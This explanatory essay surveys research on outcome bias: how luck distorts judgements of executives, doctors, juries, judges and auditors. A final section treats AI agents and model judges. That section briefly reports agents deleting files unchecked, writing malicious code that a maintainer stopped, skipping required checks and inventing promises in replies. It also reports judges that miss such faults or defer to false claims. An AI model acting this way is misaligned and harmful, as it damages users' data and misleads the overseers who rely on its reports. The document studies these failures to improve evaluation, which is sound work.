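Many companies can decide at the end of the year whether to pay a bonus, so their executives have to trust a promise. *Should companies reward CEOs for being lucky?* argues that if good luck makes that promise easier to keep, it can make sense to promise larger bonuses for lucky years. None of these explanations would apply to a goal scored off the post.

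Measurements of luck are also less reliable in business than in sport. Researchers can't directly observe the lucky part of a company's profits, so they have to estimate it, and the first step of such an analysis can involve at least nine choices about data and method. An industry's average performance only approximates luck, since a good executive may have expanded into that industry because she expected it to grow.

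In later data, from 1997 to 2016, pay for luck was present in the first decade and declined in the second. The 2008 financial crisis did not explain the decline, which coincided with rules that made companies count stock options as an expense and disclose more about executive pay. If greater transparency caused the decline, it probably did so by helping shareholders monitor boards, which fits skimming better than outcome bias. But disclosure could also have made directors think harder about what they were paying for, so the decline is consistent with either explanation.

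### When luck prevents a disaster

A near miss is a risky decision that could have caused harm but by luck did not. Near misses are very hard for reviewers to judge because the result is good, but the events leading up to it may include warning signs.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, had people rate the manager of a space mission. The manager's decisions led to a success, a failure, or a near miss in which only chance saved the mission. The raters included students, NASA employees, and NASA contractors. They rated the manager similarly after the near miss and the success, and significantly lower after the failure.

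A near miss and a failure have the same cause and differ only by luck. Suppose serious faults develop in 10% of missions under careful managers and 30% under careless ones, and that half of the missions with faults succeed by chance. Careful managers will then have near misses in 5% of missions and failures in another 5%, while careless managers will have 15% of each. Both results are three times as likely under a careless manager, so a reviewer should count a near miss against a manager as much as a failure, but Dillon and Tinsley's raters treated the near miss like the success.

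Dillon and Tinsley's next experiments tested how people act after a near miss. Participants chose between a safer and a riskier way of continuing a mission. All of them received data on how often such missions fail, and some also received a paragraph about earlier near misses. Those who received the paragraph were more likely to choose the riskier option.

Dillon and Tinsley explain this by distinguishing calculated risk, which is a statistic, from felt risk, which is how dangerous the situation seems. They argue that people who know of earlier near misses feel safer, and that this feeling affects their choice even though they have the statistic.

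Feeling safer is sometimes reasonable. Suppose a homeowner thinks a hurricane is equally likely to have a 10% or a 40% chance of wrecking her house, so she estimates the risk at 25%. If the house survives three hurricanes, she should lower her estimate to about 17% by Bayes' rule, because a sturdy house is more likely to survive all three. But if good records had already established that the risk was 40%, she should keep that estimate, since about 22% of houses with that risk survive three hurricanes by luck.

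Dillon and Tinsley considered whether their participants were updating in this way. They supplied the failure data, so participants had less to learn about the odds from earlier escapes. A participant who distrusted the data could still have treated an escape as evidence about the odds, just as readers of the heart case could have doubted the 8% figure.

A lucky escape can also make people more cautious. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied when this happens in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, using hazards such as hurricanes and a storm approaching an oil rig. People underestimated the danger of the next hazard and took fewer precautions when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but they took more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened.

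The details of the escape can suggest either interpretation. If a hurricane leaves a house undamaged, its owner may think it can withstand hurricanes. Another owner, whose house also survives but who finds a fallen tree where she usually parks, is more likely to think about what would have happened if her car had been there. Only she can see how the storm could have hurt her, though the first owner might have been just as close to losing her roof.

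A reviewer therefore needs to know whether a lucky escape revealed a fault. If a pump cracked but held, or an AI agent deleted a file that happened to have a backup, the hazard was real and the good result shouldn't reassure the reviewer. If nothing visibly went wrong, the good result may be weak evidence of safety, and the reviewer needs to know how often similar risks have ended badly.

Airlines seem to have had the same difficulty as the people in the experiments. Georgetown University describes research by Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley on whether airlines become safer after near misses. Airlines improved after accidents and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger.

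## How are professionals judged after a bad result in medicine, law and auditing?

Reviewers in medicine, law and auditing usually judge professionals more harshly after a bad result, even when the work was the same. But the effect depends on what the reviewers have to decide. Anesthesiologists approved of the same care much less often when the patient's injury was permanent, while judges ruled on the legality of a police search in much the same way whether or not they knew what it had found. Some harshness is justified, because a bad result can be evidence of negligence. In studies of auditors, people overreacted to a bad result when the case for negligence was weak and underreacted when it was strong.

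### The same care, a worse injury

In 1985, the American Society of Anesthesiologists began a study of closed malpractice claims to find out what causes injuries and how often poor care contributes to them. The study relies on anesthesiologists to read about each case and judge the care, so its leaders wanted to know whether those reviewers were biased, according to APSF's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*.

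Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, tested whether the permanence of a patient's injury affects how physicians judge the care. They took 21 cases in which patients had suffered temporary or permanent injuries and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They divided the versions at random into two sets and gave them to 112 practicing anesthesiologists who did not know the purpose of the study. The reviewers rated the care in each case as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge, using only their own idea of reasonable and prudent practice.

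The proportion of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when Caplan and colleagues made a temporary injury permanent, and rose by 28 points when they made a permanent injury temporary. The effect was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs when each was tested individually. If reviewers had simply marked cases down because the invented endings made them less believable, ratings would have fallen in both groups.

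A summary on the US government's patient-safety website, AHRQ PSNet's *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (2011), describes the care as "approximately 30% more likely" to be judged substandard after a severe outcome. That is easy to misread, because the original figures are percentage points. If 70% of reviewers approved of the care after a temporary injury and 39% after a permanent one, the proportion who did not approve would have doubled, from 30% to 61%. (Some of those reviewers might have called the care impossible to judge, which is not the same as finding fault with it.)

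Part of the change may have been reasonable, as it may have been for the nurses who read about the bed railing. If a case summary doesn't say how long a patient was short of oxygen, permanent brain damage suggests that the anesthesiologist was slow to notice. A 30-point difference seems large for such an inference, but Caplan and colleagues did not calculate how much the injury should have mattered, so the exact amount of bias is unknown.

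A later study, *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias in acute unplanned medical care*, included reviewers who were told no outcome. In it, 191 doctors, most of them emergency physicians, rated the quality of care in four cases. In three, they gave lower ratings after a bad outcome than after a good outcome or none. The comparison with no outcome shows that bad outcomes lowered the ratings, not just that good outcomes raised them. In the fourth case, about a patient with a headache, the outcome made no difference. The researchers had written that case as an example of excellent care, so perhaps doctors are less easily swayed when the care is plainly good, though one case is not much evidence for this.

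Asking several colleagues to review the same case may not help a hospital catch a biased reviewer, because the colleagues can share the bias. In *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988), 42 anesthesiologists reviewed 48 reports of mishaps and agreed about the appropriateness of the care more often than chance would explain. If the reports told them how badly each patient had fared, a shared reaction to the injuries could have produced some of that agreement.

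### Referrals after a patient's death

When a surgeon's patient dies, the referring physician can judge the surgeon informally by sending her next patient to someone else. Sarsons (2017), in *Interpreting Signals in the Labor Market*, used these referrals to study how physicians respond to surgeons' results and whether the response depends on the surgeon's sex.

Sarsons used a 20% sample of 2008–2012 claims to Medicare, the US health insurance program that mainly covers older people. She looked for patients who died within seven days of an operation, then matched female surgeons with male surgeons in the same specialty who had lost a similar patient after the same or a very similar procedure. The surgeons in each of the 7,757 pairs also had similar experience and had been receiving similar numbers of referrals. Sarsons focused on physicians who had made fewer than ten referrals to the surgeon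 before the death, because those who had worked with a surgeon for longer reacted less to a death.

Before a patient's death, male and female surgeons both averaged 0.65 referrals per quarter from the referring physician. Afterwards, men received 0.10 more and women 0.22 fewer, a drop of 34% for women. The gap lasted for up to a year and a half. Women were also sent lower-risk patients after a death. According to Sarsons, a man would have had to lose three patients to be treated like a woman who had lost one.

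After unexpectedly good results, by contrast, referrals doubled for male surgeons and rose by 70% for female surgeons. Sarsons defined these results as operations among the riskiest 1% in which the patient survived and did not return to the hospital within 30 days.

The physician is choosing a surgeon for future patients, and a death may be a good reason to choose a different one, so this isn't a clean test of outcome bias. Sarsons found that a surgeon who had lost one patient was more likely to lose another. But this was equally true of men and women, so it can't explain why physicians reacted more strongly when a woman's patient died. Other physicians kept referring patients to the women as before, so she found no sign that the women were turning patients away. Male surgeons' patients might have been sicker than the data showed, which would make a death less informative about the surgeon.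 But to explain the difference, those patients' risk would have had to be 70 percentage points higher than it appeared.

After a woman's bad result, physicians also became less likely to start referring to other women in the same specialty, but a man's bad result did not affect referrals to other men. Sarsons concludes that the physicians could be following Bayes' rule only if they started with mistaken beliefs about how ability varies among male and female surgeons. Reviewers can therefore count the same evidence more heavily against one person than another, and a check on a reviewer's average severity would miss this.

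### A flood, before and after

In American law, someone who causes harm is usually liable for negligence only if they failed to take reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a comparison of costs in a 1947 case. If B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it and L is the loss an accident would cause, failing to take the precaution is negligent when

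B < P × L

A court should use the probability of an accident as it appeared beforehand, but by the time a case reaches court, everyone knows the accident happened. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested whether people can still apply the rule fairly.

In an invented case, the city of Duluth has built a drawbridge and must decide whether to pay an operator to watch it through the winter, when there is no river traffic. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and could prevent a flood by raising the bridge if ice or debris threatened to block the river. A flood would cause $1 million in damage. By Hand's formula, the city should hire the operator if the annual probability of a preventable flood is above 10%.

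The 76 participants, all students at Stanford University, watched slides and listened to a tape of about 30 minutes. On the tape, 25 of them heard a city committee deciding whether to hire the operator. The other 51 heard a trial held after the city had decided not to hire an operator. A loose barge and ice had blocked the river during the first winter, and the owner of a flooded bakery was suing. The same actors gave almost identical testimony in both versions, and all the students were told about the 10% threshold. The judge also told the jurors to use the probability as it stood when the city made its decision.

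Only 24% of the students on the committee chose to hire the operator, but 57% of those at the trial found the city negligent for not hiring one.

The testimony gives some reason to side with the committee. In the previous 60 years, the river had reached dangerous levels in only five, or about 8%, and it had never risen as high as the new bridge. A flood like the one in the story also needed something to block the water. A retired dock inspector recalled that boats had broken loose four or five times in 40 years, but he couldn't say when. Kamin and Rachlinski don't assume that the committee was right, noting that people may underestimate dangers that haven't happened yet. If so, the foresight judgments would have been too low.

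The students at the trial also rated the flood as more likely, at about 13% on average compared with about 9% for the committee. These overall averages combine the separate ones Kamin and Rachlinski report for students who favored the precaution and those who did not. A difference of roughly four percentage points went with more than twice as many findings against the city. A small shift can change the verdict when the evidence is close to the threshold for liability, as it probably is in many disputed cases.

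However, the students' probability estimates may not have caused their verdicts. Among students who reached the same verdict, those at the trial and those on the committee gave similar estimates. Some may have first decided whom they agreed with, then chosen a number above or below 10% to match.

The two tasks differed in more than timing, since a committee plans for the future while a trial tends to make people think about blame. Kamin and Rachlinski left out the usual instruction that the person suing has to prove the case, an instruction that might have made the jurors more cautious. Their jurors were also students who did not discuss the case. Even so, the experiment reproduces a problem real defendants face, because they too make decisions in one setting and defend them in another.

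About half the jurors were also instructed to think of ways events could have turned out differently. This made almost no difference, as 56% of them held the city responsible, compared with 58% of the others. However, groups of about 25 are too small to rule out a modest benefit.

### Sitting judges

In 2001, Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich reported on 167 federal magistrate judges who had taken a series of reasoning tests. In one, a prisoner appealed after a lower court dismissed the prisoner's lawsuit and imposed a penalty for filing it. Each judge read one of three outcomes of the appeal, then said which of the three had been most likely given the facts. Judges tended to choose the outcome they had read, as Fischhoff's students had done with the war in Nepal, even though judges have more practice at setting aside information they shouldn't use.

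American police usually need "probable cause" to carry out a search, meaning good enough reason to expect evidence of a crime. What they find cannot make an unlawful search lawful, but ordinary people have trouble applying this rule. Kamin and Rachlinski describe a 1989 experiment in which students and adults called for jury duty considered a lawsuit against police officers over an allegedly illegal search. Participants were more sympathetic to the person suing if the search had found nothing than if it had found damning evidence.

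In a study published in 2011, Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich tested judges on the same problem. Some judges decided whether to issue a warrant for a search that had not taken place. Others considered the same facts after a search had found incriminating evidence, and decided whether a court could use it. Judges who knew about the evidence gave a higher probability that the search would find something, but they were about as likely as the others to rule that the police had probable cause. Bigus and Georgiou, in *How to Design Auditor Liability When Judges Suffer from Hindsight Bias*, summarize the research as showing more bias when judges establish facts than when they make rulings.

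The wording of the legal tests may explain some of the difference from the flood study. The jurors in Duluth had to rule against the city if they put the probability of a flood above 10%, so an increase from 9% to 13% changed the verdict. Probable cause has no agreed number. Even a judge who becomes more confident that a search would succeed can still compare the facts with those of earlier cases, in which courts have said what is and isn't enough. Judges also know that they usually hear about searches because the police found something, which may make them more careful.

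Knowing the result also affected auditors' estimates and decisions differently. In *The Effects Of Hindsight Bias On Auditors' Confidence In Going-Concern Judgments*, Anderson (2011) asked 114 auditors from international firms to estimate whether a troubled chemical company would survive for another year. She told some that it had gone bankrupt, some that it had survived, and the rest nothing about the result. Knowing the result influenced their estimates, but she found no evidence that it changed which formal audit opinion the experienced auditors would have issued. However, these auditors were making their own decisions, and the result might have influenced them more if they had been judging a colleague's.

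Judges let results affect their assessment of other professionals. In *Outcome Knowledge, Experience, and Judges' Evaluation of Audit Quality*, Duh and Lin (2010) found that judges in Taiwan rated an audit lower when they knew that the client company had failed. More experienced judges were less affected. But Anderson found in 2000 that hindsight bias was just as strong among experienced auditors as among new ones.

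### The L'Aquila earthquake

It can be hard to tell what a court is judging after a disaster, as a case from L'Aquila, Italy, shows. In early 2009, a long series of small earthquakes alarmed people in the city. A government commission on major risks met there on March 31 to discuss them. Six days later, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people.

Prosecutors charged six scientists and engineers, and Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's civil protection department, with negligent manslaughter and causing injury through negligence. They accused the seven men of assessing the risk superficially and giving the public incomplete, imprecise and contradictory information. News reports often said, wrongly, that the scientists were on trial for failing to predict the earthquake. The prosecution argued that the men's reassurance had caused some residents to stay indoors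 that night instead of going outside after a tremor, as was the local custom. Before the meeting, De Bernardinis had told a television interviewer that the small earthquakes were a good sign because they released energy, which is not a sound basis for reassurance.

In October 2012, a judge convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison. In November 2014, an appeals court acquitted the six scientists and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, holding him responsible for the reassurance. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later.

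Both the trial court and the appeal judges knew about the earthquake, and no other court considered the same meeting without knowing what followed. Comparing the two rulings therefore can't establish that the first verdict was hindsight bias and the appeal corrected it. The earthquake certainly led to the trial, since prosecutors would hardly have investigated if the tremors had died away, but it may not have determined the verdict.

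The charge combined two questions that hindsight affects differently. The first is whether the experts underestimated the risk. Most series of small earthquakes end without a large one, so a low estimate could have been correct on March 31 even though the disaster occurred. The second is whether officials told people something false or reassured them more than the evidence justified. A reviewer could have criticized De Bernardinis's statement about released energy on the day he made it, but the court could assess the claim that his words caused deaths only after the earthquake.

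### Too harsh or too lenient

Financial auditors examine a company's accounts and give an opinion on whether they are reliable. As Duh and Lin point out, investors usually sue an auditor only after the company has failed, so the judge or jury already knows the result. Many experiments have found that people think an auditor is more likely to have been negligent when they know the company failed. Researchers often treated this as a bias and looked for ways to reduce it.

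Peecher and Piercey (2008), in *Judging audit quality in light of adverse outcomes*, argued that people should usually become more suspicious of an auditor after a failure, because a juror rarely knows everything the auditor did. To demonstrate bias, researchers therefore have to show that people change their minds by the wrong amount.

Peecher and Piercey therefore compared people's judgments with those Bayes' rule would give from each person's own prior beliefs. Suppose a juror at first thinks there is a 10% chance that an auditor was negligent. She also thinks that a bad result would follow 30% of negligent audits and 10% of careful ones. After a bad result, she should put the chance of negligence at 25%. If she says 40%, she is 15 points too harsh. Now suppose the evidence was worse for the auditor and the juror began at 60%. The same result should take her to about 82%. If she says 70%,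 the bad result has made her more severe, but she is still about 12 points too lenient.

In the experiments, people judged auditors too harshly when their Bayesian probability of negligence was relatively low and too leniently when it was relatively high. *Judging Auditor Negligence* (Grenier, Peecher and Piercey, 2007) puts the switch from harshness to leniency at about 40%. Peecher and Piercey call the excessive harshness "outcome bias" and the excessive leniency "reverse outcome bias". Their use of "outcome bias" includes cases in which the result is real evidence but people give it too much weight.

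They had predicted the pattern from prospect theory, which describes how people make choices involving risk. According to the theory, people treat small probabilities as if they were larger and large ones as if they were smaller. In 1992, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed this formula for the weight w that people give to a probability p:

w(p) = p^γ ÷ [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

With γ at 0.61, their estimate for gambles that people could win, a probability of 10% gets a weight of about 19%, and a probability of 80% gets about 61%. If people judged negligence in exactly this way, they would treat a 55% chance like one of about 45%. That could decide a case, because American civil courts generally require negligence to be more likely than not. A juror could hold a disaster against an auditor and still clear him, even though her own beliefs implied that he was probably negligent.

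So a bad result may make reviewers more severe without making them too severe, and may even improve their judgment. Anderson notes that when the Bayesian probability of negligence was relatively high, Peecher and Piercey's participants made better judgments in hindsight than in foresight. This is also a problem for attempts to make reviewers ignore results. Grenier and colleagues found that most existing methods reduced harshness in weak cases but increased leniency in strong ones.

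The comparison can show that a juror was consistent but not that she was right, because it takes her starting beliefs as given. If hindsight had already led her to exaggerate how often careful audits avoid such failures, the calculation would include that mistake. The pattern might also come from a habit of avoiding extreme answers, which would raise low probabilities and lower high ones whatever the subject. Peecher and Piercey found the same pattern when people judged without knowing the result, so the cause is probably not specific to knowing it.

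Their objection is weaker against experiments like the one on the heart operation, where the outcome should not have changed people's judgments at all. It applies much more to the anesthesiologists, who may have had good reason to infer something from the injury.

Results seem to affect jurors much as Fischhoff found they affected his students. In *Outcome information and the evaluation of auditor performance* (2002), an experiment with 71 people acting as jurors, the result changed how they interpreted the evidence, which in turn affected their view of the auditor. An unanswered letter from a customer might look like a routine delay if the company survives and like a sign of fraud if it collapses.

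Professionals sometimes cite hindsight bias in their own defense. Wirecard, a German payments company, filed for bankruptcy in June 2020 after allegations of €3.2 billion in accounting fraud. According to Bigus and Georgiou, the European Securities and Markets Authority questioned why German enforcement bodies had not responded faster. One of them, the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel, replied that hindsight bias had distorted the criticism. But the *Financial Times* had raised questions about Wirecard's accounts in 2015 and published several articles alleging fraud in 2019. Reviewers could ask how the panel should have responded to those articles when they appeared, without relying on knowledge of the later bankruptcy.

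### How auditors might respond

Auditors who expect courts to be biased may do more work than is worthwhile. Bigus and Georgiou analyze this with a simple model in which a judge with hindsight bias underestimates the auditor's effort by an amount Δ. In the model, the probability that an auditor fails to notice that a company is in trouble is 1 ÷ (1 + x), where x is the cost of the auditor's effort.

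Suppose an auditor spends x thousand dollars on effort, and investors' expected loss is 100 ÷ (1 + x) thousand dollars, or $100,000 if she makes no effort. The combined cost, x + 100 ÷ (1 + x), is lowest when x is 9, so the law should require $9,000 of effort. An auditor who faces a biased judge has to spend $9,000 plus Δ to appear careful enough. If Δ is $3,000, she will spend $12,000, and her clients will pay for $3,000 of extra work that reduces expected losses by less than $3,000.

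A stronger bias can remove this distortion. The auditor could instead spend $9,000, accept that the judge will find her negligent, and expect to pay $10,000 in damages. Once Δ is more than $10,000, this is the cheaper choice, so she returns to the right amount of effort but pays for losses that weren't her fault. The model behind these predictions assumes that the auditor knows how biased the judge is. Real auditors can only guess, and they may also care about their reputations.

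### Reviewers, records and standards

The studies differ in who judged, what they knew and how clearly anyone had defined good work.

| Setting | Who judged | What they had to go on | Standard | Effect of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anesthesia, Caplan and colleagues | Practicing anesthesiologists | Written cases based on malpractice claims | Each reviewer's own idea of prudent practice | About 30 points fewer "appropriate" ratings after a permanent injury |
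| Surgery, Sarsons | Referring physicians | The patient's result and their own experience of the surgeon | None | Referrals down 34% for women after a death, but not down for men |
| Flood, Kamin and Rachlinski | Students | The full testimony on tape | A formula with a 10% threshold | 57% against the city, compared with 24% in favor of the precaution beforehand |
| Police searches, Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich | Judges | A written account of the facts | A legal test developed in earlier cases | Higher probabilities, but similar rulings |
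| Auditing, Peecher and Piercey | People judging an auditor's negligence | Both detailed and abstract cases | Bayes' rule, applied by the researchers | Too harsh in weak cases, too lenient in strong ones |

Expertise did not prevent the effect among the anesthesiologists, who were judging the kind of work they did themselves. A written standard did not prevent it in the flood study either. That study had the most precise rule, but the result still had a large effect because jurors had to estimate the probability on which the rule depended. A standard would probably be more resistant if it specified actions that a reviewer could check, such as whether the engineer tested the pump. None of these studies directly compared the two types of standard.

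Auditing has detailed professional standards, but they leave room for judgment. *Juror decision-making in professional liability cases*, a dissertation about lawsuits against auditors, argues that both hindsight and an ill-defined standard of care bias jurors. A juror who isn't sure how much checking an auditor should have done can decide, after a company collapses, that the auditor should have done more.

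Some auditors also face reviews that aren't prompted by a bad result. In the United States, a public regulator inspects firms that audit companies with publicly traded securities. According to the accounting researcher Aobdia, it inspects a firm every year if the firm regularly audits more than 100 such companies, and at least every three years otherwise. The inspectors are experienced former auditors who spend about a week on each audit they select, reading the working papers and questioning the team. They may know how the company has done since, and they rely partly on records that the auditors wrote themselves. But because the inspections follow a schedule, inspectors can find careless audits of companies that are still in business and whose investors have had no reason to sue.

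## How does luck distort judgements of AI agents' actions?

Luck can make an AI agent's sound action look careless and its unsound action look safe, and this misjudgement can affect the agent's later choices. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) found that language models chose the worse of two tools 11.6% of the time after reading a lesson based on an unlucky failure, compared with 0.4% after reading something irrelevant. The evidence about model judges, language models that grade AI systems' work, is less direct. A judge that reads only an agent's final reply cannot detect faults that leave the reply unchanged. Several current models overcorrected slightly when told to ignore a known outcome, whereas people usually correct too little.

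An agent's action can be sound or unsound, and its result can be good or bad. Take an agent that looks after a company's website and customer files:

| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Sound action | The agent tests an update on a copy of the site, then installs it. The update works. | The agent runs the same tests, but the update contains a rare error that they could not have revealed. The site goes down for an hour. |
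| Unsound action | The agent deletes old customer files without checking for copies. A colleague happens to have copied them the day before. | The agent deletes the files without checking, and no copies exist. |

A reviewer who grades by results will penalize an agent whose deletion causes an outage and pass one whose deletion happens to do no harm. The harmless deletion is a near miss, and Dillon and Tinsley found that raters graded near misses much like successes. Sometimes another person prevents the harm, and the agent deserves no credit for that. In August 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a software maintainer's refusal had stopped an agent's malicious code.

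Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions. Of these, 900 are sound and fail 2% of the time, and 100 are unsound and fail 20% of the time. On average, 18 sound actions and 20 unsound ones will fail, so nearly half of the failures will follow sound actions, while 80 unsound actions will do no harm.

### Lessons from an unlucky failure

After some AI agents finish a task, a language model writes a note about what the agent should learn from it, and the agent reads the note before doing a similar task. One such system, ReasoningBank, uses different instructions for writing notes after successes and failures. If a failure was due to bad luck, the model may still write a rule based on it.

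To test this, Nakayashiki created 256 artificial versions of routine jobs such as exporting data and sending invoices. Each job offered two tools that cost the same and differed only in reliability. A log covered the last 180 to 365 runs of each tool, in which the better one had worked 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%. Nakayashiki made sure that in every job, the better tool would still be clearly better after any single result. In one example, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the worse one in 145 of 240. Another failure would lower the better tool's success rate only from 84.2% to 83.8%.

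The experiment started with a scripted earlier run in which an agent had picked one of the tools. Nakayashiki decided whether that run succeeded or hit a temporary error, so the result did not depend on the quality of the choice. A language model wrote a lesson from the run, following ReasoningBank's instructions with small changes. A fresh session of the same model then read the log, the result of the earlier run and the lesson, and named the tool it would use first in the next run. For comparison, other sessions read an irrelevant fact instead, or a lesson written after the opposite result. Eleven models gave 90,084 usable answers.

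When the better tool had failed by chance, models given the resulting lesson picked the worse tool in 11.6% of cases. Models given an irrelevant fact instead picked the worse tool in 0.4% of cases, although they also had information about the failure. The difference was about 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.7 to 12.7). In the example above, switching to the worse tool would raise the chance of a failed run from about 16% to 40%.

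The lesson had this effect only when paired with news of the failure. When models read the same lesson after a report that the better tool had succeeded, they picked the worse one 0.2% of the time.

Some lessons gave advice that was sensible in one situation and wrong in another. After a backup tool failed, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that an agent should immediately try the other backup tool in the same run. That could rescue an unfinished job, but the model then cited this advice as a reason to begin the next run with the worse tool. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, wrote in one lesson that an agent should expect a failure in roughly 1 in 8 runs and that the failure did not show the choice had been wrong. Nakayashiki did not measure how common either type of lesson was.

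Whether switching tools was a mistake depends on what a failure could show about the tool. In half of the jobs, the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. These jobs resemble draws from Baron and Hershey's ordinary deck of cards, so switching was an error. The effect in these jobs was about 4 percentage points. In the other half, the log contained only the counts, so a recent failure might have been a sign that the tool had broken, and some switches may have been defensible. The effect in those jobs was about 18 points.

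Even in those jobs, the lesson gave the model no new facts about the tools. But the model's only information about its notes was that they came from earlier runs, so it could have treated them as drawing on wider experience. The experiment also measured the model's next choice, not its grade for the previous one, so it is better evidence of what outcome bias can lead to than of the bias itself.

Lucky successes had almost no effect on which tool models chose. When the worse tool had happened to work, models picked it 0.4% of the time after reading the lesson and 0.3% of the time after reading an irrelevant fact. In the human experiments, by contrast, people who learned of near misses became more willing to take the risk again.

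ReasoningBank's instructions may explain why only bad luck mattered. After a failure, they tell the model to work out why the run failed and how to prevent it, which assumes that something was wrong with the run. After a lucky success, the log still contains clear evidence for the better tool. Another possible explanation is that, in the scripted runs, the agent gave a reason for choosing the better tool but none for choosing the worse one. Nakayashiki tested neither explanation.

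Two changes to the instructions reduced the effect of bad luck. The first added a three-sentence note that told the model to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known beforehand, not to treat a single outcome as evidence by itself, and to recommend a different action only if the decision had been unsound. With this note, models chose the worse tool 7.5% of the time after an unlucky failure. The second change used the same instruction after both successes and failures, and allowed the model to write that nothing needed to change. That lowered the figure to 3.1%.

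The table shows how often each model chose the worse tool after the better one had failed by chance.

| Model | Lesson | Lesson with the decision-quality note | Lesson from the single instruction | Irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
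| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The note eliminated the problem in Gemini 3.8 Flash but had no effect on it in Mistral Large 4, so a developer would have to test it on the model they use. None of the failures in the study meant that a tool had really broken, so we don't know whether these instructions would also stop an agent from learning from a failure when a tool has broken.

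Developers could also miss the problem if they test only whether models follow unexplained instructions. Nakayashiki planted a note that told the models to use the worse tool but gave no reason. Kimi K3 never obeyed it and Grok 4.7 did so in only 4 of 1,024 answers, yet lessons from unlucky failures misled both models.

Nakayashiki published the plan and the analysis code before collecting the data, so the main result probably doesn't come from picking a favorable analysis afterwards. But each model read only one lesson, in an artificial job with two options, and the study doesn't show how often real agents face such choices. Language models also did most of the research, including the reviews of the study, and no outside person has reviewed it.

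### Judges that see only the reply

Companies often check an agent's work by asking a model judge whether the agent's final reply handled the request well. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, examined what such a judge misses. He simulated a customer-support desk where the agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, confirm that the customer is eligible, pay the right amount and reply. He produced 300 faulty runs by changing one thing at a time in correct runs, then mixed them with 100 correct ones.

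In 200 of the faulty runs, the final reply was identical to the correct version's. For example, an agent might skip the eligibility check but still refund the right amount, so the customer would get the same message.

A small language model that read only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these 200 faulty runs, depending on the type of fault. It flagged the correct versions just as often, including 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds. It could not tell faulty runs from correct ones because the request and reply were the same in both. Mohammadi therefore recommends comparing a judge's verdict on each faulty run with its verdict on the matching correct run.

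When the same model saw every step and had to check each one, it flagged all 200 faulty runs and none of the 100 correct ones. With only 100 correct runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%.

The judge's verdicts depended on its instructions as well as on what it was shown. In another version, Mohammadi showed the judge every step but told it to report a fault only if the reply gave a reason to. The judge still flagged all 100 refunds that the agent had made without the eligibility check or for the wrong amount. But it flagged only 32 of the 50 runs in which the agent had looked up the policy for an invented product, and only 6 of the 50 in which the agent had fetched the order again instead of reading the policy.

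The judge that checked the agent's steps missed most of the invented promises in its replies. In 50 runs, the agent followed the procedure correctly but added an invented promise to its reply, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that nobody had mentioned. The judge caught only 9 of these, and 8 of them contained the same sentence about a voucher.

These results are related to outcome bias, but they don't test it directly. Outcome bias means misusing information about a result, whereas the reply-only judge lacked information about the process. When an agent skips the eligibility check but happens to refund the right amount, a reply-only judge passes the run because it can't see the skipped check. A judge with outcome bias would see the skipped check and excuse it because the refund was correct. Mohammadi changed the steps and kept the reply the same, but a direct test would change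 only what happened after the steps, as Baron and Hershey did with the heart operation. Toubia and colleagues came closer to such a test with simulated participants, but the participants' uniform approval made it inconclusive.

The perfect score for checking steps may not carry over to real mistakes. Mohammadi also let the small model act as the agent in 60 runs. Automatic checks found 13 failures, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of these failures and 4 of the 47 runs that had passed the checks. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the failures, but also 18 of the runs that had passed.

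*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists a weakness of model judges that is closer to outcome bias, called "fallacy oversight", in which a judge ignores errors in the reasoning and considers only whether the final result is correct. One example is an answer that 3.8 is greater than 3.11 because it has fewer digits. The conclusion is true, but the same rule would make 3.8 greater than 3.91. A judge that gives this reasoning full marks is rewarding luck. But if the task was only to name the larger number, full marks would be fair.

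### When a judge hears that a run failed

Someone who asks a model judge to review an incident will often tell it that something went wrong. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied how a similar remark affects four judges that could investigate for themselves by reading everything the agent had done, running code and querying databases. After each judge reached a verdict, they had it review the run again with a note saying that a domain expert had confidently reached the opposite conclusion.

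The false note overturned up to 40% of the judge's correct first verdicts. In most of the two Claude judges' reversals (67% to 75%), the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion in its own words and then deferred to the expert. In one case, a judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows of a database but still marked the run as a failure. On four of the five sets of tasks, false claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false claims of success did.

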